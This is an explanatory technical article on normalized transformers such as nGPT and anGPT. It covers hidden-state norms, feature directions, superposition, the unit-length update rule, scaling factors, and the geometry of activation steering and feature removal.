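# Normalized transformers on the hypersphere: architecture, interpretability, steering and cost

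## Vectors, angles and features inside a transformer

A normalized transformer is a neural network for language whose hidden vectors and weight vectors all have length one, so a vector can carry information only through its direction. Ordinary transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, don't have this constraint. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA introduced the best-known normalized version in *nGPT*, mainly to speed up training. The design also interests researchers who study the insides of language models. They often assume that a model stores a concept as a direction, and a network in which only directions matter might make concepts easier to locate, adjust and delete. Whether it does, and how much ability the model loses under the constraint, depends on some facts about ordinary transformers.

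### The hidden state

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it holds a vector called the *hidden state*, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The hidden state starts as the token's embedding, a vector from a learned table, and then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms each token's state separately. The model adds each block's output to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state with each vocabulary token's output vector and converts the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities.

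The hidden state is a running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and described it as a communication channel between layers. What one block adds stays there unless a later block adds its negative. They also pointed out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The individual coordinates therefore have no built-in meaning, which is one reason to look at directions instead.

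### Length and angle

The *norm* of a vector is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vector (3, 4) has norm 5 and the vector (8, 6) has norm 10. Their *dot product* is the sum of the products of matching entries, 3×8 + 4×6 = 48. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the *cosine similarity*, 48/(5×10) = 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Doubling (8, 6) doubles the dot product to 96 but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.96. If both vectors have norm 1, their dot product equals their cosine similarity. The set of all vectors with norm 1 is the *unit hypersphere*, which is a circle in two dimensions and the surface of a ball in three.

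Ordinary transformers already rescale vectors. *RMSNorm* divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Before that multiplication, the result always has norm $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). *LayerNorm* also subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing, and adds a learned offset after multiplying. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that one can fold the mean subtraction, learned factors and offset into neighbouring weights of a trained model, which leaves only a division by one number. That number still makes interpretability harder because it depends on the entire hidden state, so nobody can work out exactly what one block contributed to a logit without knowing what all the others added.

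The usual arrangement is the *pre-norm transformer*:

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{ATTN}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))$$

Each block reads a rescaled copy of the hidden state $h$, and the model adds the block's output to the original, unscaled $h$. Rescaling preserves the direction of $h$ but removes almost all information about its length, which affects how far the block's output turns $h$. For example, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to the hidden state turns a state of length 2 by about 27 degrees, but a state of length 20 by only about 3 degrees. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, stress that the block cannot correct for this token by token because the rescaling removes the information it would need.

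The same paper explains why the norm tends to grow with depth. Adding a perpendicular vector always lengthens the original, by Pythagoras, and adding one that points partly along the original lengthens it more. Only writes that consistently point backwards would keep the norm from growing, and these are unlikely to arise by chance in a space of many dimensions. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of the 48-layer GPT2-XL, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. They guess that this happens because normalization makes old content hard to cancel precisely but easy to outweigh with slightly larger new content. In some models, they found that the norm fell instead.

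The norm of the hidden state also depends on where normalization is applied. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) compares three placements. Normalizing after each addition ("post-norm") keeps the variance of the hidden state roughly constant but can weaken the training signal in deep networks. Pre-norm lets the variance grow exponentially with depth as training proceeds. Normalizing both the input and the output of each block, as the open model Gemma 2 does, makes the growth roughly linear. Ordinary transformers therefore differ considerably in how their norms change with depth, so a comparison with a normalized transformer depends on the baseline.

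Norms also differ between tokens, and a few unusual tokens account for most of the variation. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) tracked a pre-norm model that gained layers during training. The root mean square of regular tokens rose from 7.1 to 11.5, while that of tokens marking document boundaries rose from 119 to 425. The first token of a text is also an outlier. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that its norm spikes 310-fold at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and 11-fold at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12b.

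Apart from these special tokens, norms within a single layer are fairly steady. Heimersheim relied on this in his work on GPT-2, and Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found that norms at a given layer fall within a narrow range across prompts. A length constraint removes two large effects, the growth of norms with depth and the outlier tokens' norms, but it probably changes less among ordinary tokens at the same layer, which already differ mostly in direction.

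### Concepts as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the text being in French or a sentence being sarcastic. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that each feature has its own direction in hidden-state space, and that the model represents several features at once by adding their directions, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave the idea its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The standard example comes from older word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

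The linear representation hypothesis is less settled than its popularity suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025 alone. They distinguish a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version, and the weak one is almost impossible to refute. They propose limiting each claim to a specific feature, at a specific place in a specific model, on a specific dataset. That seems right, and it means that a clean direction for sentiment in one model is poor evidence about deception in another.

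A model with 4,096 numbers per token has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, and language surely calls for more features than that. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that the model fits in more features by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in tiny networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the trained network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more than two, but they interfered with each other, so one active feature looked like faint activity in others. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so this interference does little harm.

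High-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. If two unit vectors are chosen at random in $d$ dimensions, the space can be rotated so that the first lies along the first axis, and their cosine is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ entries add up to one, so a typical entry has size around $1/\sqrt{d}$. The average absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sqrt{d}$, or $0.80/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.10 in 64 dimensions and 0.012 in 4,096. A cosine of 0.1 between two concepts is therefore unremarkable in a small experimental network but much larger than expected by chance in a full-sized model. Lee and colleagues note that finding unrelated concepts nearly perpendicular in a large model is weak evidence of structure, because random directions would be nearly perpendicular too.

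Small overlaps between features add up. If 50 features with random directions are active at equal strength in 4,096 dimensions, the noise they add to a reading of another feature has a typical size of $\sqrt{50/4096}$, about 0.11. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough to store $m$ features, with at most $k$ active at once, and read each one with a dot product. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound. Because this number grows only with the logarithm of $m$, a layer can hold exponentially many features, but it grows with the square of the number active at once.

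Garg and colleagues also distinguish the vector that writes a feature from the vector that reads it. The phrase "the direction of a feature" could refer to either. Suppose a model writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), which overlap with a cosine of 0.6. A dot product with (1, −0.75) still recovers the amount of "cat" exactly, and one with (0, 1.25) recovers the amount of "happy", because each reading vector is perpendicular to the other feature's writing vector.

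Some concepts do not fit on a single line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the months likewise. They count each circle as a single feature because no rotation of the plane it lies in splits it into two parts that vary independently or never occur together. By editing hidden states in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that colours, years and dates trace curved shapes in vectors already scaled to length one, so such curvature would survive in a normalized network. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists a harder case, a recurrent network (an older design) that encodes a token's position in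 concentric layers. These layers differ in radius, which a network that fixes its vectors at unit length cannot reproduce.

### Tools for reading and editing

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a concept from hidden states. If it predicts the concept accurately, its weights give a candidate direction for that concept. But the researcher has to pick the right concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

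A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of directions used. Researchers then infer what each direction represents from the texts that activate it.

*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states while it runs, most simply by adding a multiple of a feature direction. In a well-known demonstration, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amplifying it pushed the model's answers towards the bridge.

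*Suppression* removes the part of the hidden state that lies along a feature direction. For a direction $v$ of length one, the edited state is $h - (h \cdot v)v$. The model's weights don't change, so switching off the edit brings the feature back. *Weight ablation* is permanent because it sets to zero the weights that write the feature and those that read it.

### Finding, moving and removing

Finding a direction for a feature does not guarantee that the feature can be controlled. A researcher may be able to find a feature but not move it predictably, or do both but not remove it cleanly.

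Probes and sparse autoencoders test whether a feature can be found in a model's activations. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and a successful probe is evidence only of formation. It shows that the information is present in linear form, but later layers may not use it, in which case pushing activations along that direction will have little or no effect on the feature's role in the output.

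For steering to be predictable, its effect should grow with the size of the added vector and be similar from one token to the next. This is harder in pre-norm models because the same vector turns a short hidden state much more than a long one, a point Figliolia and Millidge make about blocks. A steering strength tuned on one layer or one kind of token may therefore be far too weak or too strong on another.

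Clean removal is even harder, because features share the space. In the two-dimensional example above, a hidden state that holds only "cat" is the vector (1, 0). Suppressing the direction of the vector used to read "cat" leaves (0.36, 0.48). The "cat" reading falls to zero, but the "happy" reading rises from zero to 0.6. A probe for "cat" alone would show complete success, so a fair test of removal also has to measure the concepts that the edit was not meant to change.

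## How normalized transformers are built

A pre-norm transformer fixes the length of the copy of the hidden state that each block reads, but the hidden state itself and the weight vectors can grow. In nGPT, Loshchilov and colleagues keep both at length one. This makes RMSNorm unnecessary and changes how each block's output is combined with the hidden state. It also makes the values in several parts of the network very small, which a few learned multipliers correct.

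### Unit-length weights

nGPT's training code divides each token's input and output embeddings by their own norms after each training step, so the embeddings differ only in direction. In an ordinary model, two tokens whose output vectors point the same way can still get different logits, because one vector may be longer.

nGPT also fixes the length of the vectors in the blocks' matrices at one. In a matrix that reads from the hidden state, each vector has as many entries as the hidden state (1,024 in the smaller of the two models that Loshchilov and colleagues trained). Multiplying the hidden state by the matrix takes its dot product with each vector. Because the hidden state and the vectors all have length one, each dot product is a cosine similarity, so the input to an MLP neuron measures how closely the hidden state matches that neuron's direction. The matrices that write back to the hidden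 state also consist of unit vectors of this size, one per neuron in the MLP. Each neuron therefore has one unit vector for writing and others for reading, and they can point in quite different directions.

The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, takes its usual step. The code then rescales each weight vector to length 1. Suppose a weight vector is (1, 0) and the step adds (0.05, 0.1). Rescaling the result, (1.05, 0.1), gives about (0.996, 0.095), which is 5.4 degrees from the original vector. The part of the step that pointed along the original vector has almost no effect. Weight decay, which normally pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step, would have no lasting effect on length either, so nGPT drops it. It also drops warm-up, the initial phase of training that normally uses a reduced learning rate.

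*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) warns against a common mistake in distributed training, which is to normalize only the copy of the parameters that the model runs with. The optimizer can work on a separate copy, which then remains unconstrained.

### The update rule

The two updates in each layer of nGPT are

$$h_A = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{ATTN}(h)), \qquad h \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(h + \alpha_A (h_A - h))$$

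$$h_M = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{MLP}(h)), \qquad h \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(h + \alpha_M (h_M - h))$$

Here $\mathrm{Norm}$ divides a vector by its length and, unlike RMSNorm, has no learned factors. The attention block takes $h$ as input without normalizing it first, since $h$ already has length one. The block's output is scaled to length one to give $h_A$. The model moves $h$ part of the way towards $h_A$ and puts the result back on the hypersphere. The MLP block then updates $h$ in the same way. No normalization is necessary after the last layer.

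In two dimensions, if $h = (1, 0)$, the proposal is $(0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, then moving a fifth of the way along the straight line from $h$ to the proposal gives $(0.8, 0.2)$, which has length 0.825. Dividing by that length gives about $(0.970, 0.243)$, so the hidden state has turned by 14 degrees. In nGPT, the same proposal and $\alpha$ produce the same turn at any depth and for any token, whereas in a pre-norm transformer the turn would depend on the length of the hidden state.

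The straight line is a shortcut. The exact way to go a fifth of the way along a sphere is to cover a fifth of the angle, which here means 18 degrees and a result of $(0.951, 0.309)$. Spherical linear interpolation does this with

$$\mathrm{SLERP}(a, b; \alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,a + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,b$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$. The shortcut falls short by less when the proposal is nearer. For a proposal 30 degrees away, it turns the state by 5.9 degrees and the exact formula by 6. When Loshchilov and colleagues trained a model with the exact formula, its loss was only 0.08% lower and each training step took about 10% longer, so they kept the shortcut. It does behave oddly in one case. A proposal of $(-1, 0)$, directly opposite the hidden state, gives $(0.6, 0)$, which normalizes back to $(1, 0)$, so the state does not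 move at all.

Each update also shrinks all earlier content, by a factor of 0.970 in the example. A 24-layer model makes 48 such updates, after which the original embedding would have a weight of about 0.23. This differs less from a pre-norm model than it seems to, because there the embedding keeps its full size but becomes a smaller share of a growing total.

### Eigen learning rates

The number $\alpha$ is a vector, with a separate learned value for each coordinate of the hidden state. Loshchilov and colleagues call these values *eigen learning rates*, after the German word for "own" and an analogy with optimization. If $h - h_A$ is treated as a gradient, the update is one step of gradient descent with a different step size for each coordinate, and the final normalization returns the result to the hypersphere. A forward pass then resembles an optimizer taking two steps per layer to predict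 the next token. The analogy is limited because the blocks do not compute the gradient of any stated loss while the model runs.

An eigen learning rate is easier to interpret than a scaling factor whose meaning depends on the size of a block's output weights. Loshchilov and colleagues compare it with ReZero, a 2020 design that adds $\alpha h_T$ to the hidden state, where $h_T$ is a block's raw output. Doubling the block's output weights and halving $\alpha$ doesn't change what a ReZero network computes, so $\alpha$ alone doesn't show how much the block matters. In nGPT the proposal always has length one, whatever the scale of the output weights, so a rate of 0.2 always means a step a fifth of the way toward the proposal in that coordinate. The sign of a rate carries no information because the output weights can absorb it, so nGPT uses absolute values to keep the rates readable.

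One drawback is that an nGPT block can't leave a token's hidden state nearly unchanged by outputting a vector close to zero, as a pre-norm block can. Normalization stretches even a tiny output to full length, and the rates are the same for every token, so they can't shrink the update for just one. The block can leave the state nearly unchanged only if its normalized output is close to the state itself. The state still turns further for some tokens than for others, but only because the angle between the state and the normalized output varies.

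Because nGPT has one rate per coordinate, the rotation that leaves an ordinary transformer's behaviour unchanged would alter nGPT's. The rates multiply the old hidden state as well as the new proposal, so they cannot be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. Individual coordinates therefore have some built-in meaning in nGPT, and its hidden space is not quite one where only angles matter. A single rate for all coordinates would restore the symmetry, and it raised the loss by only 0.22% in the 0.5-billion-parameter ablation by Loshchilov and colleagues.

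### Scaling factors

Several parts of a transformer need larger numbers than cosine similarities can supply.

The output layer shows the problem most clearly. Softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities, gives token $i$ a probability of $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the right one has the highest possible logit, 1, and all the others have the lowest, −1. The right token then gets

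$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 49{,}999\,e^{-1}} \approx 0.00015$$

which is only about seven times the probability from guessing at random. Even this is out of reach in practice, since it would require 49,999 tokens to share one output vector. nGPT therefore multiplies each logit by a learned scaling factor $s_z$, with one value per vocabulary token. If the right token has a cosine of 0.5 and the rest have 0, a factor of about 22 is enough to give the right token a probability of one half.

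In an ordinary transformer, the lengths of the output vectors do this job. As Loshchilov and Ginsburg point out, any output vector is a length multiplied by a unit vector, so $s_z$ is equivalent to that length. A pre-norm transformer also normalizes the hidden state just before the output layer, so the two designs can compute the same logits from the same direction.

Attention needs a similar correction. Each *head* in an attention block computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* vector from every hidden state. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key is an attention score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. Ordinary transformers divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query, because random vectors with entries of typical size one have dot products of typical size $\sqrt{d_k}$.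 nGPT scales queries and keys to length one, which makes the typical dot product $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, so it multiplies by $\sqrt{d_k}$ instead. With 64 entries, a typical dot product of 0.125 becomes a score of 1, and the largest possible score is 8. A learned factor $s_{qk}$ for each coordinate then lets a head sharpen its attention or give some coordinates more weight.

Each neuron in nGPT's MLP has two reading vectors, which produce cosines $u$ and $\nu$, and the neuron outputs $u \cdot \mathrm{SiLU}(\nu)$, where $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$. With 1,024 dimensions, the average size of a random cosine is 0.025. SiLU is almost linear for inputs this small, mapping 0.025 to 0.0127 and −0.025 to −0.0123, about half the input in each case. To make the function more nonlinear, nGPT multiplies $\nu$ by $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, which turns those inputs into 0.8 and −0.8, and SiLU maps these to 0.55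 and −0.25. Learned factors $s_\nu$ and $s_u$ adjust each neuron further. Multiplying every neuron's $u$ by the same constant would have no effect, because nGPT normalizes the block's output.

Loshchilov and colleagues suggest that the scaling factors compensate for the magnitude information that normalization removes. They do so for the weights. In an ordinary network, a longer reading vector makes a neuron respond more sharply and a longer output vector makes a token's logit more sensitive, and the scaling factors restore both effects. But the factors are fixed after training and are the same for every token, so they cannot restore differences in length between one token's hidden state and another's. Some token-by-token magnitude does survive inside the blocks, where nGPT lets the values and the neurons' outputs vary in size until the block finishes.

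Most of these factors don't seem to need to be learned. When Loshchilov and colleagues fixed the attention and MLP factors at 1 and used one learned number for all logits, the loss rose by 0.40%. This simpler version would be easier to study, because its attention scores and neuron inputs are cosines multiplied by known constants.

Adam, the optimizer, changes every parameter by roughly the same amount per step, regardless of its size. The entries of a unit vector with 1,024 dimensions have a typical size of 1/32, so a step small enough for them would barely change a factor near 1. nGPT therefore stores several of the factors, and the eigen learning rates, at 1/32 and rescales them during the forward pass, so that each step changes them by about the same proportion as the other weights.

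### Query-key normalization and cosine attention

Most models that use normalization of this kind apply only one part of it. *Query-key normalization* fixes the lengths of queries and keys and leaves the hidden state and the weights as they are in a pre-norm transformer. Henry and colleagues introduced it in 2020. An attention score is

$$q \cdot k = \|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\theta$$

and during training the two lengths can keep growing. The scores then become so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, which can destabilize training.

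Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* that the lengths of queries and keys are also useful. A longer query makes a token's attention more selective. If two keys of length 1 have cosines of 0.8 and 0.2 with a query, the first key gets 65% of the weight when the query has length 1 and 99.8% when it has length 10. A longer key changes how strongly its token affects all the later tokens that attend to it. Query-key normalization removes both kinds of control.

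Tao and colleagues tested whether models use key lengths by swapping the lengths between texts while keeping each key's direction unchanged. This raised the loss by 0.188 in a standard model with 190 million parameters, but by only 0.00012 in a model with query-key normalization, as expected given that its key lengths carry almost no information. Before any swapping, the normalized model had the lower loss. Standard models evidently rely on key length, but a model of this size learns other methods when trained without it.

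Implementations differ in how closely the attention score follows the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between query and key. The most common one applies RMSNorm to queries and keys with a learned factor for each coordinate, so the score is a weighted cosine. *Cosine attention* uses a single factor $g$ instead, which makes the score exactly $g\cos\theta$. The recipe for small language models in *IMU-1* (2026) is equivalent, because it applies RMSNorm without per-coordinate factors and then multiplies by one learned number.

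Query-key normalization is now common. Among the open-weight models of 2025, OLMo 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 use it. The fact sheets in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* also list it for several 2026 models: Google's Gemma 4 12B, Tencent's 295-billion-parameter Hunyuan preview, Thinking Machines Lab's 975-billion-parameter model, Aleph Alpha's 78-billion-parameter model and the MiniMax models of June and October. Meta's two open models, released in August and October, use a version without learned factors. If they then divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ as usual, their scores equal $\sqrt{d_k}\cos\theta$, the same as nGPT's before training. The sheets for IBM's Granite 4.1 and Mistral's trillion-parameter model do not list the technique, but they are short, so these models may still use it.

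One alternative to normalizing both queries and keys is QK-Clip, which the Kimi team at Moonshot used in 2025 to limit oversized attention scores directly. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) contrasts it with normalization. QUEST normalizes only the keys, so each token can still control how selective its own attention is. Tao and colleagues built a third option, QK-MAP, which passes the hidden state through sines and cosines of learned frequencies before computing queries and keys. Each sine-cosine pair always has length one, but scaling up the hidden state changes the values in the pairs. This matters for interpretability because the direction of a fixed-length vector can still encode magnitude.

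Evidence is mixed on whether query-key normalization helps with long texts. Raschka reports that the Cohere team dropped it from its Tiny Aya model because it could interact badly with long contexts. In tests on 7-billion-parameter models, Tao and colleagues found that it weakened the contrast between attention to relevant evidence and attention to distracting text. In nGPT, however, Loshchilov and colleagues found that removing it made almost no difference on texts of the training length but hurt predictions on longer ones.

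### Bounded weights and approximate normalization

Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) introduced anGPT, an "approximately normalized" design between query-key normalization and nGPT, in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*. They wanted nGPT's benefits without having to calculate so many exact lengths. nGPT normalizes six times per layer: the query, the key, both proposals and both updated hidden states. anGPT keeps the first four normalizations and replaces the last two with multiplication by a number that does not depend on the hidden state.

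This works because lengths in high-dimensional spaces are predictable. When a random unit vector with $d$ entries is multiplied by a matrix of $r$ random unit vectors, each of the $r$ results is a cosine whose square averages $1/d$, so the output has a squared length of about $r/d$. An MLP that expands 1,024 entries to 4,096 therefore produces vectors of length about 2, and multiplying by 0.5 brings them back to about 1. Franke and colleagues derive constants like this for each linear map and estimate one for the activation function by simulation. After training, the constants can be merged into the weights, so they add no computation when the model runs.

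For the update, the expected squared length of $h + \alpha(h_A - h)$ is $1 - 2\alpha + 2\alpha^2$ when the proposal is perpendicular to the hidden state. With $\alpha = 0.2$ this is 0.68, and dividing $(0.8, 0.2)$ by $\sqrt{0.68}$ gives $(0.970, 0.243)$, the same result as in nGPT. But if the proposal is 60 degrees from the hidden state, dividing by the same constant gives a vector of length 1.11. The hidden state in anGPT therefore stays near the hypersphere but not exactly on it, and its length can still carry some information.

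anGPT also constrains its weights less than nGPT does. Franke and colleagues require only that each weight vector have a length of at most one, so anGPT can switch off a reading vector by shrinking it to zero. nGPT can't, because its vectors always have a length of one. In practice, most of the lengths in anGPT move towards one. The two models also normalize along different dimensions. anGPT limits the length of the weights going into each output of a matrix, whereas nGPT always normalizes along the hidden-state dimension. For matrices that read from the hidden state, these are the same vectors. For matrices that write to it, only nGPT gives each neuron's writing vector a length of one, so only in nGPT can a researcher compare these vectors with a feature direction using dot products alone.

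| Design | Queries and keys | Hidden state | Weight vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm transformer | any length | any length; blocks read a rescaled copy | any length |
| Query-key normalization | fixed length, then usually a learned factor per coordinate | as in pre-norm | any length |
| Cosine attention | length one, with a single factor on the score | as in pre-norm | any length |
| anGPT | length one, with a single factor on the score | close to one | at most one |
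| nGPT | length one, then a learned factor per coordinate | exactly one | exactly one |

One family of methods falls outside this ordering because it constrains the weights and leaves the hidden state free. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes optimizers that rescale each weight matrix as a whole to a fixed norm after every step. A 30-billion-parameter research model from November 2026, listed in Raschka's gallery, uses one of these optimizers with query-key normalization. Individual vectors within a matrix can still differ in length, so the matrix's outputs are not cosine similarities. The word "hypersphere" in a paper's title doesn't guarantee that the model's hidden states have a fixed length.

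### Earlier hyperspherical networks

The separate parts of nGPT predate it. In 2016, Salimans and Kingma proposed weight normalization, which splits each weight vector into a length and a direction and trains them separately. The length stays free, but separating it makes it possible to study what happens without it. In 2017, Liu and colleagues built image classifiers around the angles between inputs and weights, which they called deep hyperspherical learning. The same year, Wang, Xiang and colleagues published NormFace, a method for checking whether two photographs show the same person. It scales both the image vectors and the class vectors to length one during training. This confined the scores, as it does at nGPT's output layer, and they also solved the problem with a multiplier.

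Wang and Isola gave the approach a more general justification in 2020. They studied contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph. They described two properties of good representations on the hypersphere. *Alignment* means that related inputs land close together, and *uniformity* means that inputs overall spread evenly over the surface. Both properties correlated strongly with performance on later tasks. They also noted that a linear classifier can easily separate a well-clustered class on a hypersphere from everything else. This works because a flat cut through a sphere slices off a cap, and a tight cluster fits inside one.

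nGPT itself did not begin as a combination of these ideas, according to Loshchilov and colleagues. Loshchilov had experimented in 2023 with controlling the norm of a transformer's weights directly instead of using weight decay. Training went faster, but the attention matrices still stretched some directions far more than others, and normalizing each matrix as a whole did not help. Normalizing the individual vectors inside the matrices did. Since RMSNorm already places the hidden state on a sphere, apart from its learned factors, the next step was to put everything there.

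### Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts models

Many models of 2026 replace some of the transformer's attention and MLP blocks with other kinds of blocks. Loshchilov and Ginsburg adapted nGPT to one such architecture, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3. It replaces most of the attention blocks with *Mamba-2* blocks, which keep a running summary of the text so far instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. It also replaces the MLPs with *mixture-of-experts* blocks, each of which contains many small MLPs, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The largest model they trained follows Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts layers and six attention layers. It has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3.2 billion are active for any one token.

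The update rule carries over unchanged because it requires only a proposal of length one, whatever kind of block produced it. Loshchilov and Ginsburg normalize the input and output matrices of the Mamba-2 blocks, the experts' matrices and the router's vectors. With router vectors of length one, the choice of experts depends on cosine similarities, which are again small numbers. The router applies a sigmoid function, which maps 0 to 0.5. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between random vectors has an average size of 0.018, and the sigmoid of that is 0.504, so all experts would get nearly the same score. A learned multiplier, which starts at $0.5\sqrt{2048} \approx 23$, raises the result to about 0.6. A second multiplier does the same for the inputs of the Mamba-2 blocks. Each multiplier is a single number, which treats all directions equally, and separate values for each coordinate worked no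 better.

Other changes concern training. Because each weight vector has a fixed length, a training step amounts to a rotation, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg cap the rotation at each step. The cap rises from zero to one degree over the first tenth of training and applies to all normalized vectors except the embeddings. They also dealt with a side effect of the logit factor $s_z$, which multiplies the error signal that training sends backwards through the network. In an earlier nGPT model with 8 billion parameters, the average of $s_z$ kept growing during training, which amplified the signal to every layer in a way the learning-rate schedule did not account for. The new recipe divides $s_z$ by its average on the backward pass and leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

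The 2026 recipe is also slightly more complex than the original nGPT. It restores warm-up, which nGPT had removed, for $s_z$ and most of the Mamba-2 parameters, and it adds a modified optimizer. The 30-billion-parameter model needed about half as many training tokens as its unnormalized counterpart to reach the same loss, but the unit-length constraint can't explain the whole reduction because so many other things changed at once.

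Other developers have used the update rule in different kinds of network. A 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model of October 2026, also in Raschka's gallery, runs its middle 20 blocks twice with the same weights and uses nGPT's update throughout. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) applies nGPT to a model that generates text by gradually transforming noise, in which each token can attend to both earlier and later tokens. Its eigen learning rates vary with how far the transformation has progressed, instead of being constants.

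## What the geometry implies for finding, steering and removing a feature

Some consequences of unit length follow from the definitions by algebra, without experiments. The algebra gives exact numbers for a single edit to one vector. The blocks of a trained network also respond to that edit, so the numbers for what happens afterwards depend on assumptions.

Let $s$ be a feature direction of length one and $r$ the norm of a hidden state. The *concept score* $c$ is the cosine similarity between the hidden state and $s$. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, use these quantities to separate how steering rotates the hidden state in ordinary models from how it changes the state's norm.

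### How far a dose turns the state

Steering usually adds $a s$ to the hidden state, where the number $a$ is the dose. The part of the state along $s$ goes from $rc$ to $rc + a$, and the rest stays as it was. Dividing by the new norm gives the new concept score:

$$c' = \frac{rc + a}{\sqrt{r^2 + 2arc + a^2}}$$

When a state contains none of the feature ($c = 0$) and has norm 10, a dose of 5 gives a new score of 0.447 and turns the state by 27 degrees. At norm 50, the same dose gives a score of 0.100 and a turn of 6 degrees.

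Aparin and Gaintseva solve the same equation for the dose that produces a chosen score $\gamma$:

$$a = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

The dose is proportional to the norm $r$. Raising $c$ from 0 to a target of 0.5 takes a dose of 5.8 at $r = 10$ and 28.9 at $r = 50$.

How much this matters within one layer depends on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva measured norms three quarters of the way through seven models. For the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation was 6–9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. They attribute Gemma's larger spread to where it places its normalization. With a spread of 8%, a dose that gives a score of 0.447 at the average norm gives 0.42 one standard deviation above the average and 0.48 one below. With Gemma's spread, the same dose gives 0.31 and 0.73. For generated tokens, which steering usually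 edits, the spread was 11–16% in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, 21% in Gemma and 90% in the untuned Llama-3.1-8B.

In a normalized network $r$ is always 1, so a dose of 0.5 moves any state with a score of 0 to 0.447, at any layer and for any token. The angle of the turn still depends on the starting score. The same dose moves a state from 0.6 to 0.81, a turn of 17 degrees, and from −0.6 to −0.12, a turn of 30 degrees. A researcher who wants every token to end at the same score must therefore still compute a separate dose for each token.

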